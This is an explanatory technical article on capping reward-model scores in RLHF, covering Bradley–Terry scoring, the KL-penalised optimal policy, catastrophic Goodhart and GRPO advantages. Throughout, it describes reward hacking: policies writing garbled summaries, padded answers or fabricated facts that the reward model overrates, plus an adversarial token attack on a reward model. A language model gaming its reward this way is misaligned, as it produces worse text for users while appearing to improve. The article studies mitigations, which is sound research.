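# Clipping reward model scores: saturation at the ceiling and the effect on exploitation

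## Reward models, exploitation and the clipped score

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Reward clipping sets a limit on that reward and replaces any value beyond the limit with the limit itself. When the program is a language model, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good people would find a piece of text. Some of these estimates are wrong, and heavy training tends to push the language model toward text that scores very high but reads badly. Clipping removes the extra reward for very high scores. How much this helps depends on where the score comes from and how training uses it.

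### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model is trained on people's choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a widely copied OpenAI study, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which summary was better. They collected about 65,000 comparisons. They then took a language model that could already write summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices.

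The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the choices. Write r(x, y) for the score of output y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers output A to output B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number, here the difference between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). The loss for a pair is large whenever the rejected output has the higher score.

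The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, so a raw score of 6 means nothing until someone chooses a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues set theirs by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. The formula also puts no upper bound on scores. Increasing one response's lead over another from 5 points to 10 raises the predicted probability that it is preferred only from 99.3% to 99.995%, but when the score is used as a reward, the second five points count as much as the first five.

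### Raising the score under a penalty

The language model in training is the policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over possible outputs. It starts as a copy of the reference policy, normally a model that has already learned from human-written examples. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over outputs that the policy produces, and it is zero when the two policies match. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the training code subtracts β times the log ratio from the score of each sampled output. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer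 and keeps outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy can be small. If β is 0.05 and training has made an output a million times more likely than it was under the reference policy, the penalty is 0.05 times the natural log of a million (about 13.8), or about 0.7. A reward model flaw that adds three or four points to the output's score easily outweighs that penalty.

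Most of the experiments on clipping use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each round, the policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, predicts the reward, and each output's advantage is calculated from the difference between its actual and predicted reward. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep each update small, PPO limits the credit it gives for moving the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band around 1. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative, has no critic. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each score, usually dividing the result by the spread of the group's scores.

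### What exploitation looks like

A policy can raise its score by writing better text or by finding text that the reward model overrates. The second route, called exploitation here, is also known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shift of probability towards outputs that maximise the learned reward while the true objective gets worse.

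Stiennon and colleagues produced reward model exploitation on purpose. They trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty β from strict to lax, and had labellers compare the results with the human-written summaries. Under light optimisation the summaries improved. With more optimisation, the labellers approved of them less than the reward model predicted. Under the heaviest optimisation, the predictions were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences, so higher scores went with worse summaries.

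One Reddit user posted about a broken fridge and a landlord who had done nothing about it for a month. An over-optimised policy's summary of the post opened "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and closed with "pls halp". The policy used nearly the same words to summarise posts about a roommate and the rent, a girlfriend's secrecy, and a lost job. The summaries describe a stubborn person, a failed compromise and something "negatively effecting" someone's progress, and they include swearing. Labellers had presumably not compared any summaries like these, so the reward model was extrapolating when it scored them highly.

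*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) names padding as the most common form of exploitation in practice. Answers get longer and look more detailed without getting better. This bias towards length is easy to find in reward models before any policy trains against them. In tests by Stiennon and colleagues, when a labeller's improvements to a summary also made it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from its Chinese data, a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is. The reward model scored a longer answer with made-up facts, including his birthplace, much higher than a brief, accurate one.

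When Zheng and colleagues ran ordinary PPO against such a reward model, the loss converged and the score rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found a matching improvement in behaviour. The replies grew longer, and the distribution of scores drifted from where it began and developed a long tail. Odd scores can also arise by accident. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, answers that regularly hit the length limit and break off can take the reward model outside its training distribution, where its scores are unpredictable.

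### The cap

A long tail of suspect scores invites an obvious response, which is to cut it off. The simplest version replaces the raw score r with

min(r, c),

where c is the ceiling. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, for instance, trained with min(r, 5.0). The two-sided version also sets a floor:

clip(r, −c, c) = max(−c, min(r, c)).

Chen and colleagues used this form. With c = 5, raw scores of 1.2, 4.8, 7 and 30 become 1.2, 4.8, 5 and 5. Clipping preserves the order of the outputs below the ceiling and the differences between their scores, but the outputs that scored 7 and 30 are now tied.

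The ceiling can move during training. One method that Fu and colleagues compared clips each score to within one standard deviation of a running mean, so the ceiling moves with the policy's typical score. Zheng and colleagues subtract the mean from the score, divide by the standard deviation, and clip the result to ±δ, which in raw units puts the ceiling δ standard deviations above the mean. Other designs replace the hard limit with a smooth curve such as the sigmoid.

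Reward clipping is separate from the clipping built into PPO. PPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, which restrains the size of an update, whereas reward clipping clips the score and so changes what the policy is optimising.

The order of operations matters as well. In the objective that Chen and colleagues write down, the clip applies to the reward model's score alone, and the KL penalty comes off afterwards at full size:

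clip(r(x, y), −c, c) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Once an output's clipped score reaches the ceiling, it cannot increase, but the penalty still grows as the policy drifts further from the reference policy.

Clipping makes the arbitrary zero of the Bradley–Terry score matter in practice. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the best policy when scores are uncapped, but with a cap it can change which outputs reach the ceiling. A cap of 5 may bind on most outputs under one reward model and almost never under another. The same can happen across prompts under a single reward model, because the comparisons do not determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another.

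### From Atari to language models

Reward clipping is older than RLHF for language models, and it was introduced to handle differences in scoring between video games, not to prevent exploitation. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind built a program that learned to play seven games from the pixels on the screen. They wanted to use the same training settings for all seven, but some games award points in ones and others in hundreds, and larger rewards produce larger errors for the network to learn from. During training, they therefore counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, which is equivalent to clip(r, −1, 1) because Atari points are whole numbers. They acknowledged that the program could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. The better-known 2015 version, the deep Q-network, kept the limit.

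Three years later, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) showed more clearly how clipping affected play. It replaced the clip with a method that rescales the learning targets during training. Clipping is meant to reduce differences in scale between games, and across 57 games the typical size of the learning signal varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and by almost four with clipped ones. The paper lists a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man as worth 25 points and a ghost as worth up to 1,600. Both clip to 1, so clipping in effect rewarded the program for how often it scored, regardless of how many points it collected. The program trained with clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the one trained with rescaled targets learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

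Indifference to the size of rewards was sometimes useful. In the shooting game Time Pilot, the unclipped program went straight for the mothership, which gives a large reward and opens the next level. The clipped program ignored the mothership, shot at whatever else moved and finished with more points. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to short-sightedness, since both programs valued only rewards within the next dozen or so seconds.

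The clip came to language-model training from game-playing research. Zheng and colleagues list it among the tricks they tried in PPO and credit it to Mnih. Chen and colleagues trace it from the Atari work to the RLHF code of DeepSpeed, an open-source training library. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (2023), the paper on that code, presents the code as a complete pipeline for training ChatGPT-like models with PPO, so anyone who adopted the package also got the clip.

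Clipping reward model scores still serves the original purpose of limiting large errors during training. PPO's critic learns by squared error, so if it expects a reward of 1 and an output scores 30, the error is 841. A ceiling of 5 reduces that to 16. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's task harder and its advantage estimates unstable, which leads to overly aggressive updates. Clipping also gained a second purpose because, as Chen and colleagues write, it "ignores the excessive reward potentially achieved by hacking the reward model".

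In Ms. Pac-Man the 1,600 points were real, and the researchers accepted losing information about the size of the reward in exchange for stable training. With a learned reward model, clipping is meant to remove that information, because an extreme score may be wrong. But clipping depends only on the score, so an excellent answer that scores 9 loses as much as a garbled one that scores 9.

Early practical advice was cautious. Zheng and colleagues found that clipping steadied training. Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher scores late in the run, but higher scores did not mean better answers in human evaluation, so they could not use the score to choose the best limit. Even with a tight limit of 0.3 standard deviations, training looked stable only for a time, and the warning signs of collapse still slowly increased. They recommended a loose clip and relied mostly on other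 methods, above all the KL penalty, to restrain the policy.

This history leaves two questions open. The first is whether a ceiling stops training from driving the policy towards outlier scores, or whether exploitation continues with outputs that score at the ceiling or just under it. The second is what training does once most outputs have reached the ceiling. Successful training raises scores, so a fixed ceiling that at first clips only a few outliers may eventually clip nearly every output.

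## The best policy under a capped score

Whether a ceiling prevents exploits depends partly on what the capped objective rewards and partly on how well an algorithm such as PPO optimizes it. The first part can be worked out mathematically. For any bounded score and any positive KL coefficient β, exactly one policy is optimal, and a short formula gives its probabilities. That formula shows how often a perfectly trained policy would still produce exploits.

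### The formula

Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation, so that the penalised objective is average r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Suppose a policy shifts a sliver of probability onto output y. Per unit of probability, the shift adds r(y) to the average score and β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) to the penalty. At the best policy no such shift can help, so r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every output. Solving for π gives

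π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same calculation with a Lagrange multiplier. The result is much older, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as an update of beliefs: the reference policy is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the weight of evidence for each output.

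Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a quick proof that no other policy does as well as π*. For any policy π, the objective equals β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise. The proof needs Z to be finite, which a ceiling on the score guarantees.

Replacing r(y) with the capped score gives

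π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(min(r(y), c)/β) / Z,

with a new Z. Every output that scores c or more now gets the same multiplier, exp(c/β)/Z, so these outputs keep the relative frequencies they had under the reference policy. If the reference policy writes one of them a hundred times as often as another, so does the optimum.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, put this as a rule about pairs of outputs. At the optimum,

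log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

When two responses have the same score, the score term is zero for any β, so the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a defect because in mathematics training, where every correct answer typically earns 1, the optimal policy never favours an unusual correct solution over a common one. Under a ceiling, the same property limits rare exploits and rare excellent answers equally.

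### Ordinary, good and exploit

Suppose that 90% of the reference policy's outputs for a prompt are ordinary answers, which the reward model scores at 1. Another 9.9% are good answers, which it scores at 3. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, bad text that it scores at 10.

With β = 1 and no ceiling, the formula multiplies each starting share by e raised to its score, which gives 0.9 × e¹ ≈ 2.45 for ordinary answers, 0.099 × e³ ≈ 1.99 for good ones and 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22.03 for the exploit. The exploit therefore makes up 22.03/26.46, or about 83%, of the best policy's output. A ceiling of 3 lowers only the exploit's weight, to 0.001 × e³ ≈ 0.02. The exploit's share drops to about 0.45%, and the share of good answers rises to 45%.

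If the scores of 1 and 3 are accurate and the exploit is really worth 0, the reference policy's true average is 1.20. The true average is 0.32 under the uncapped optimum and 1.89 under the capped optimum.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. It gives KL in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| β | Exploit share, no ceiling | KL, no ceiling | Good share, ceiling 3 | Exploit share, ceiling 3 | KL, ceiling 3 |
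|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1% | 0.31 | 23% | 0.23% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 83% | 5.37 | 45% | 0.45% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 6.91 | 85% | 0.86% | 1.58 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 6.91 | 99% | 1% | 2.30 |

With a ceiling on the score, weakening the penalty mostly moves probability from ordinary answers to good ones, whereas without a ceiling it moves nearly all the probability to the exploit. The exploit's probability still rises with a ceiling, from 0.1% under the reference policy to 1% as the penalty approaches zero, because it increases along with that of every other answer at the ceiling.

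The example depends on good answers reaching the ceiling. With a ceiling of 5, the exploit again leads by 2 points. It makes up only 3% of the output at β = 1, but 32% at β = 0.5, 97% at β = 0.25, and all of it as β approaches 0. The good answers start out 99 times as common as the exploit, so by the rule from GX-Chen and colleagues, the exploit overtakes them once its lead in capped score exceeds β · log 99, or about 4.6β. If β is 0.05, a lead of 0.23 is enough. The same thing can happen on a hard prompt, even when the ceiling suits other prompts, if honest answers fall short of the ceiling and an exploit reaches it.

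### As the penalty weakens

The bottom row of the table is an instance of a general limit. As β approaches 0, even a small shortfall below the ceiling becomes decisive. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used setting, a lead of 0.1 in reward makes one of two otherwise equally likely outputs more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Outputs below the ceiling therefore vanish from the optimum, and what remains is the reference policy restricted to outputs at the ceiling:

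π*(y) → π_ref(y) / P_ref(r ≥ c) if r(y) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

P_ref(r ≥ c) is the probability that the reference policy produces an output scoring at least c. In the example it is 10% (9.9% good answers and 0.1% exploits), so the exploit's final share is 0.1/10, or 1%. Dymetman proves the limit for rewards that take only the values 0 and 1. Capped scores behave the same way once β is small enough, because then only reaching the ceiling matters. He also shows that, among all policies that always earn the top reward, the restricted reference policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy.

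Every output at the ceiling has become 1/P_ref(r ≥ c) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so that KL divergence is log(1/P_ref(r ≥ c)), which is log 10, or 2.3 nats, in the example. The capped optimum can't exceed this divergence at any β. The constant Z is at least P_ref(r ≥ c) · exp(c/β), because the outputs at the ceiling alone contribute that much. The largest multiplier, exp(c/β), divided by Z is therefore at most 1/P_ref(r ≥ c), so no output's probability can grow by more than this factor. KL is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, so it can't exceed the largest logarithm.

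The same bound limits the harm from exploits. If a class of bad outputs has probability q under the reference policy, its probability under the capped optimum is at most q/P_ref(r ≥ c), however badly the reward model misjudges those outputs. The bound is informative only when honest outputs often reach the ceiling and exploits are rare under the reference policy. Exploits that the reference policy already produces often, such as padding, can reach the ceiling easily and keep a large share of the probability.

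The capped optimum at small β works much like quantilisation, an idea from the theory of safe optimisation. A quantilising agent picks at random among good-enough actions from a trusted distribution instead of taking the action with the highest estimated value. Here the reference policy is the trusted distribution, and an output is good enough if its score reaches the ceiling. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates quantilisation with a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe but hard optimisation might select only bad apples. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and warns that adjusting the accepted level of risk can seem to improve performance until a possibly sudden failure. The three-output example contains such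 a failure, because the exploit's limiting share jumps from 1% with a ceiling of exactly 3 to 100% with any higher ceiling.

### No penalty at all

Setting β to exactly 0 is different from letting it approach 0. Without a KL penalty or a ceiling, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several outputs if they tie, as Korbak and colleagues point out. In the example, that policy always writes exploits. A ceiling of 3 makes good answers and exploits tie, so every policy that always reaches the ceiling has an average capped score of 3. The objective therefore doesn't favor a policy that writes only good answers over one that writes only exploits.

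A positive β breaks the tie, but only weakly. A policy that writes only exploits has a KL divergence of log 1000, or 6.9 nats, compared with 2.3 for the restricted reference policy. The difference of 4.6 nats makes its penalty 0.46 points larger at β = 0.1 and 0.0046 points larger at β = 0.001. Dymetman describes the unpenalised landscape as completely flat across policies that always earn the top reward, and he cites recent work on reasoning models that recommends dropping the penalty altogether. Without the penalty, the starting point and the course of training determine which outputs at the ceiling survive. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* finds that under idealised learning without regularisation, the log-ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes with the difference in their rewards, so tied outputs would keep their starting ratio. Real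 training on small random samples can drift away from this idealised path without losing any reward.

Dymetman describes a problem that remains even with a KL penalty. A neural network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly, and the objective then determines which imperfect policy is best. Any shortfall in reward lowers the objective by its full amount, while distorting the mix of top-scoring outputs lowers it by only β times the extra KL. In his toy case, three of the five possible outputs are valid. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and stays close to the ideal mix. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When β is small enough, the second policy scores higher under the objective.

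In the three-output example, this mechanism can favour exploits if training can reach only the following two policies. One reaches the ceiling 93% of the time, and only 1% of those outputs are exploits. The other writes the exploit 98% of the time and ordinary answers otherwise. The exploiting policy's average capped score is 0.10 higher and its KL divergence is about 4.8 nats larger, so it does better on the capped objective whenever β is below about 0.021. The 1% limit therefore applies to a policy that can be any distribution over outputs. If a network cannot quite eliminate low-scoring answers, a policy that exploits far more may earn a higher reward.

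### Heavy-tailed errors

The exploit in the example scores 10. With a sensible β, the KL penalty might contain even much larger errors, since extreme outputs are usually very rare under the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when it does. The paper writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty contains the errors depends on how quickly the probability of large values falls off.

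A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Incomes are a familiar example, whereas a normal distribution has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any KL allowance, however small, some policy meets the target within the allowance. The penalised objective then has no maximum, because the average score can grow without limit while the penalty goes to zero.

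The construction behind the proof raises the total probability of outputs scoring above a threshold t to k/t, where k is the desired gain. This increases the average score by approximately k or more. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly (k/t) · log(1/P_ref(r > t)), which falls towards zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. For example, if P_ref(r > t) = 1/t³, a policy can gain about 10 points by producing outputs that score above 1,000 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. It can get the same gain by producing outputs that score above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 attempts, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With the light tail P_ref(r > t) = e^(−t), the divergence is about 10 nats at either threshold. Raising t doesn't reduce it, because log(1/P_ref(r > t)) grows in proportion to t.

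If true value is light-tailed, a policy with very small KL must have almost the same true value as the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for the case where the score rises without limit but the outputs get no better. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the argument, notes that such a policy matches the reference policy most of the time and only rarely produces an output with an enormous score, so its behaviour could look normal. A reader replied that scores large enough to steer training would be easy to spot as outliers in the training logs. The post's author accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to detect to "difficult", but still worried about future training methods whose extreme rewards people could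 not observe.

No policy can have an average capped score above c, so rare outputs with very large uncapped scores can't raise the average without limit. If scores are clipped to between −c and c, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy's average capped score can exceed the reference policy's by at most 2c · √(KL/2). With c = 5 and a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, that is about 0.12 points, compared with 10 in the heavy-tailed example.

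Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but they give two warnings. First, the bound has to apply to each output. Applying a bounded function such as a sigmoid to the average score doesn't work, because a policy can still raise the average with a few enormous scores. Once the function's output is near its upper limit, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing the KL penalty, which brings it back to the reference policy's level of true value. Second, clipping can introduce its own error when large rewards are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

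Besides a bounded reward, the blog post lists a limit on how much any action's probability can grow relative to the reference policy, much as in quantilisation. Capping the score at a value c that the reference policy sometimes reaches does both, because the bounded reward keeps each output's probability under the ideal optimum to at most 1/P_ref(r ≥ c) times its reference value.

### Light tails and later replies

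Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models fit the dangerous case, using two open models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and scored 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia-based model's scores on random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous but compatible with a light tail. Because random sampling rarely finds extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring one received 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and Llama would almost never write it. Using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

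These measurements suggest that unbounded reward at negligible KL wasn't a practical danger for those models. As Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, it is strictly impossible for any model with a finite context window, because the model can produce only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum. In practice, "heavy-tailed" means that the scores follow a heavy-tailed curve over the range they cover. Capping the scores replaces the very high maximum with a much lower one.

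A ceiling can still help when scores have light tails. The three-output example has no heavy tail, and its uncapped optimum still exploits 83% of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for light-tailed scores, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches 0, provided that true value has no upper limit and error is independent of it. They concede that independence probably fails in practice. Earlier experiments by other researchers had found that true quality falls under heavy optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features which earn undeserved points also make the text worse. In an example they give, large errors occur only among outputs of middling value. Selecting for ever higher scores then selects for error, and true value stays in the middle range even though the errors are normally distributed.

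In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied what happens when true value and error are dependent. They modelled optimisation as selecting outcomes whose measured score exceeds a rising threshold. When true value and error are jointly normal and true value varies more, true value keeps rising with the threshold even if the two are correlated. They also built a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where true value is lowest. In that case, selection drives true value to its minimum, whereas heavy-tailed error that is independent of true value only returns it to the reference average. A ceiling at c would stop the selection at outcomes scoring c or more, so true value would stop falling at the level of those outcomes. If c is far out in the tail, that level may already be low.

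Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) respond more directly in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They leave the score unchanged and replace the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes a policy more heavily for making a rare output many times as likely. They prove that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the gain in average score, even when the tail is heavy. If the limit is loose enough, their best policy is the reference policy restricted to the outputs with the highest score, which is also the distribution a ceiling gives as β approaches 0. They call this case degenerate and rare in continuous problems, since a single best output usually has zero probability under the reference policy. Clipping makes it common, because a whole class of outputs then shares the top score.

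Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against a small reward model, after raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This widens the gaps between high scores without changing the ranking of outputs, roughly the reverse of what clipping does. They used a stronger reward model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. Under a KL penalty, these scores first rose and then collapsed, while under Rényi penalties they mostly rose and levelled off. Since the ranking never changed, the wider gaps were enough to cause the collapse under KL.

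Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they found heavier tails when a policy was trained to exploit a reward model's flaws. They trained a small model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it raw token IDs without the prompt. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than a normal distribution's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The attack is artificial, and a policy that writes readable answers to real prompts may never find such sequences. Still, the result makes Kwa and colleagues' samples less reassuring, since most of them came from random text or a model that wasn't being trained against the reward model they measured.

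## How ties at the ceiling remove the training signal

The formula for the best capped policy gives the policy that perfect training would reach. Real training approaches it in small updates, each estimated from a handful of sampled outputs. The estimate depends on differences between the outputs' scores, so when every output sampled for a prompt reaches the ceiling, those differences are zero and the rewards for that prompt don't influence the update.

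### One policy-gradient step

Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to increase a quantity fastest. The average score is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all outputs. Because ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y), the gradient of the average score is

average of r(y) · ∇log π(y), over outputs that the policy produces.

An algorithm can estimate the gradient of the expected score by sampling. It draws some outputs, scores them, and moves the parameters in the directions that make those outputs more likely, weighting each direction by the output's score. This raw estimate is noisy. If all scores lie between 4 and 6, the update pushes strongly to make every sampled output more likely, and the effect of the differences between scores becomes clear only after averaging over many samples.

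Subtracting a baseline b from each score removes much of the noise and leaves the average unchanged. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero, and b times zero is still zero. With G sampled outputs, the step becomes

(1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ), where Aᵢ = rᵢ − b is the advantage.

PPO takes b from the critic, while GRPO uses the mean score of the group.

If all G outputs score c or more, every capped score and their mean equal c, so every advantage is c − c = 0. The whole sum is then zero, even if one raw score was 5.1 and another was 12. If only some outputs reach the ceiling, their advantages are equal but usually not zero, so the update still doesn't favour the ones with higher raw scores over the others at the ceiling. PPO also loses these distinctions, because every output at the ceiling gets c minus the critic's prediction, which is zero once the critic has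 learned to predict c. The lost distinctions may or may not have reflected real quality.

### Eight outputs, with and without a ceiling

For example, a group of eight outputs might have raw scores of 5.2, 5.9, 6.4, 7.0, 8.5, 5.1, 12.0 and 4.9. The table gives their GRPO advantages, calculated with the population standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). Without a ceiling, the mean is 6.875 and the standard deviation is 2.23. A ceiling of 5 lowers the mean to 4.9875 and the standard deviation to 0.033.

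| Raw score | Advantage, no ceiling | Capped score | Capped score minus mean | Advantage, ceiling 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 | +2.29 | 5.0 | +0.0125 | +0.38 |
| 8.5 | +0.73 | 5.0 | +0.0125 | +0.38 |
| 7.0 | +0.06 | 5.0 | +0.0125 | +0.38 |
| 6.4 | −0.21 | 5.0 | +0.0125 | +0.38 |
| 5.9 | −0.44 | 5.0 | +0.0125 | +0.38 |
| 5.2 | −0.75 | 5.0 | +0.0125 | +0.38 |
| 5.1 | −0.79 | 5.0 | +0.0125 | +0.38 |
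| 4.9 | −0.88 | 4.9 | −0.0875 | −2.65 |

Without the ceiling, the output that scored 12.0 dominates the update. If that output is an exploit, this is the failure that *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes, in which one spuriously extreme score inflates the group's mean and standard deviation but still earns an outsized advantage. The outlier also raises the mean enough to give the output that scored 6.4 a negative advantage, although that output is above the 6.14 average of the seven outputs without the outlier.

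The ceiling removes both effects, but the group now has one low outlier instead of one high outlier. The output that scored 4.9 gets −2.65, while the output that scored 5.1 gets +0.38, the same as the one that scored 12.0.

When seven of eight outputs tie at the ceiling, the advantages don't depend on how far the eighth falls below it. If the low output scores d below the ceiling, the mean is d/8 below the ceiling and the standard deviation is √7 · d/8. The seven tied outputs are d/8 above the mean and the low one is 7d/8 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels d and gives advantages of 1/√7 ≈ 0.38 and −√7 ≈ −2.65. An output that scores 4.999 gets the same −2.65 as one that scores 2. With this normalisation, no advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7 in magnitude.

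The advantages change slightly, to +0.35 and −2.47, if the code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. In the code that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses, this constant is 10⁻⁶, which would halve the advantages only if the shortfall were about three millionths of a point.

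The other scores in the group have a much larger effect. If the output that scored 5.1 had scored 4.0 instead, the output that scored 4.9 would have an advantage of +0.11, and the update would make that output more likely.

Some versions of GRPO, the best known being Dr. GRPO, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, Dr. GRPO's advantages are the small numbers in the fourth column, which shrink in proportion to the shortfall. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps each update at full size until the last low output reaches the ceiling, and then the update drops to zero. The division therefore makes up for small shortfalls but not for rare ones, because more groups tie as low outputs become rarer. If each output has a 1 in 8 chance of missing the ceiling, all eight tie in 34% of groups. At 1 in 100, they tie in 92% of groups.

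### Small differences at full size

Full-size updates based on small score differences are useful only if those differences reflect true quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a reward model's score as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores gives every prompt about the same influence on the update. When a prompt's outputs differ little in true quality, most of that influence is noise.

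They tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with and without the division. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general instruction benchmark judged by GPT-4o, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. The answers also became slightly more varied. On math problems, where correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers 0, the division made little difference.

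Li and colleagues did not cap the scores, so their evidence about ceilings is indirect. A ceiling removes the noise in the scores of outputs well above it, which should help. But with a ceiling of 5, a group's entire training signal can depend on whether a decent answer scored 4.9 or 5.1, and an incidental choice of words might produce that difference.

Pass/fail rewards avoid the problem because their spread can't be tiny unless it is zero. In a group of eight, the smallest non-zero standard deviation is 0.33 and the largest is 0.5, a ratio of 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend items to people, contrasts these with fractional rewards, in which an item earns the share of people who chose it. If only one output in a group matches anyone's choice, dividing by the standard deviation gives it the same advantage whether it matches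 one person in 40 or all 40. One training run with fractional rewards and no length control diverged, and its KL rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally on the same kind of reward with length control, and the paper describes the amplification as a worst case, not a typical outcome. Capped reward model scores behave like fractional rewards because a score can fall below the cap by an arbitrarily small amount.

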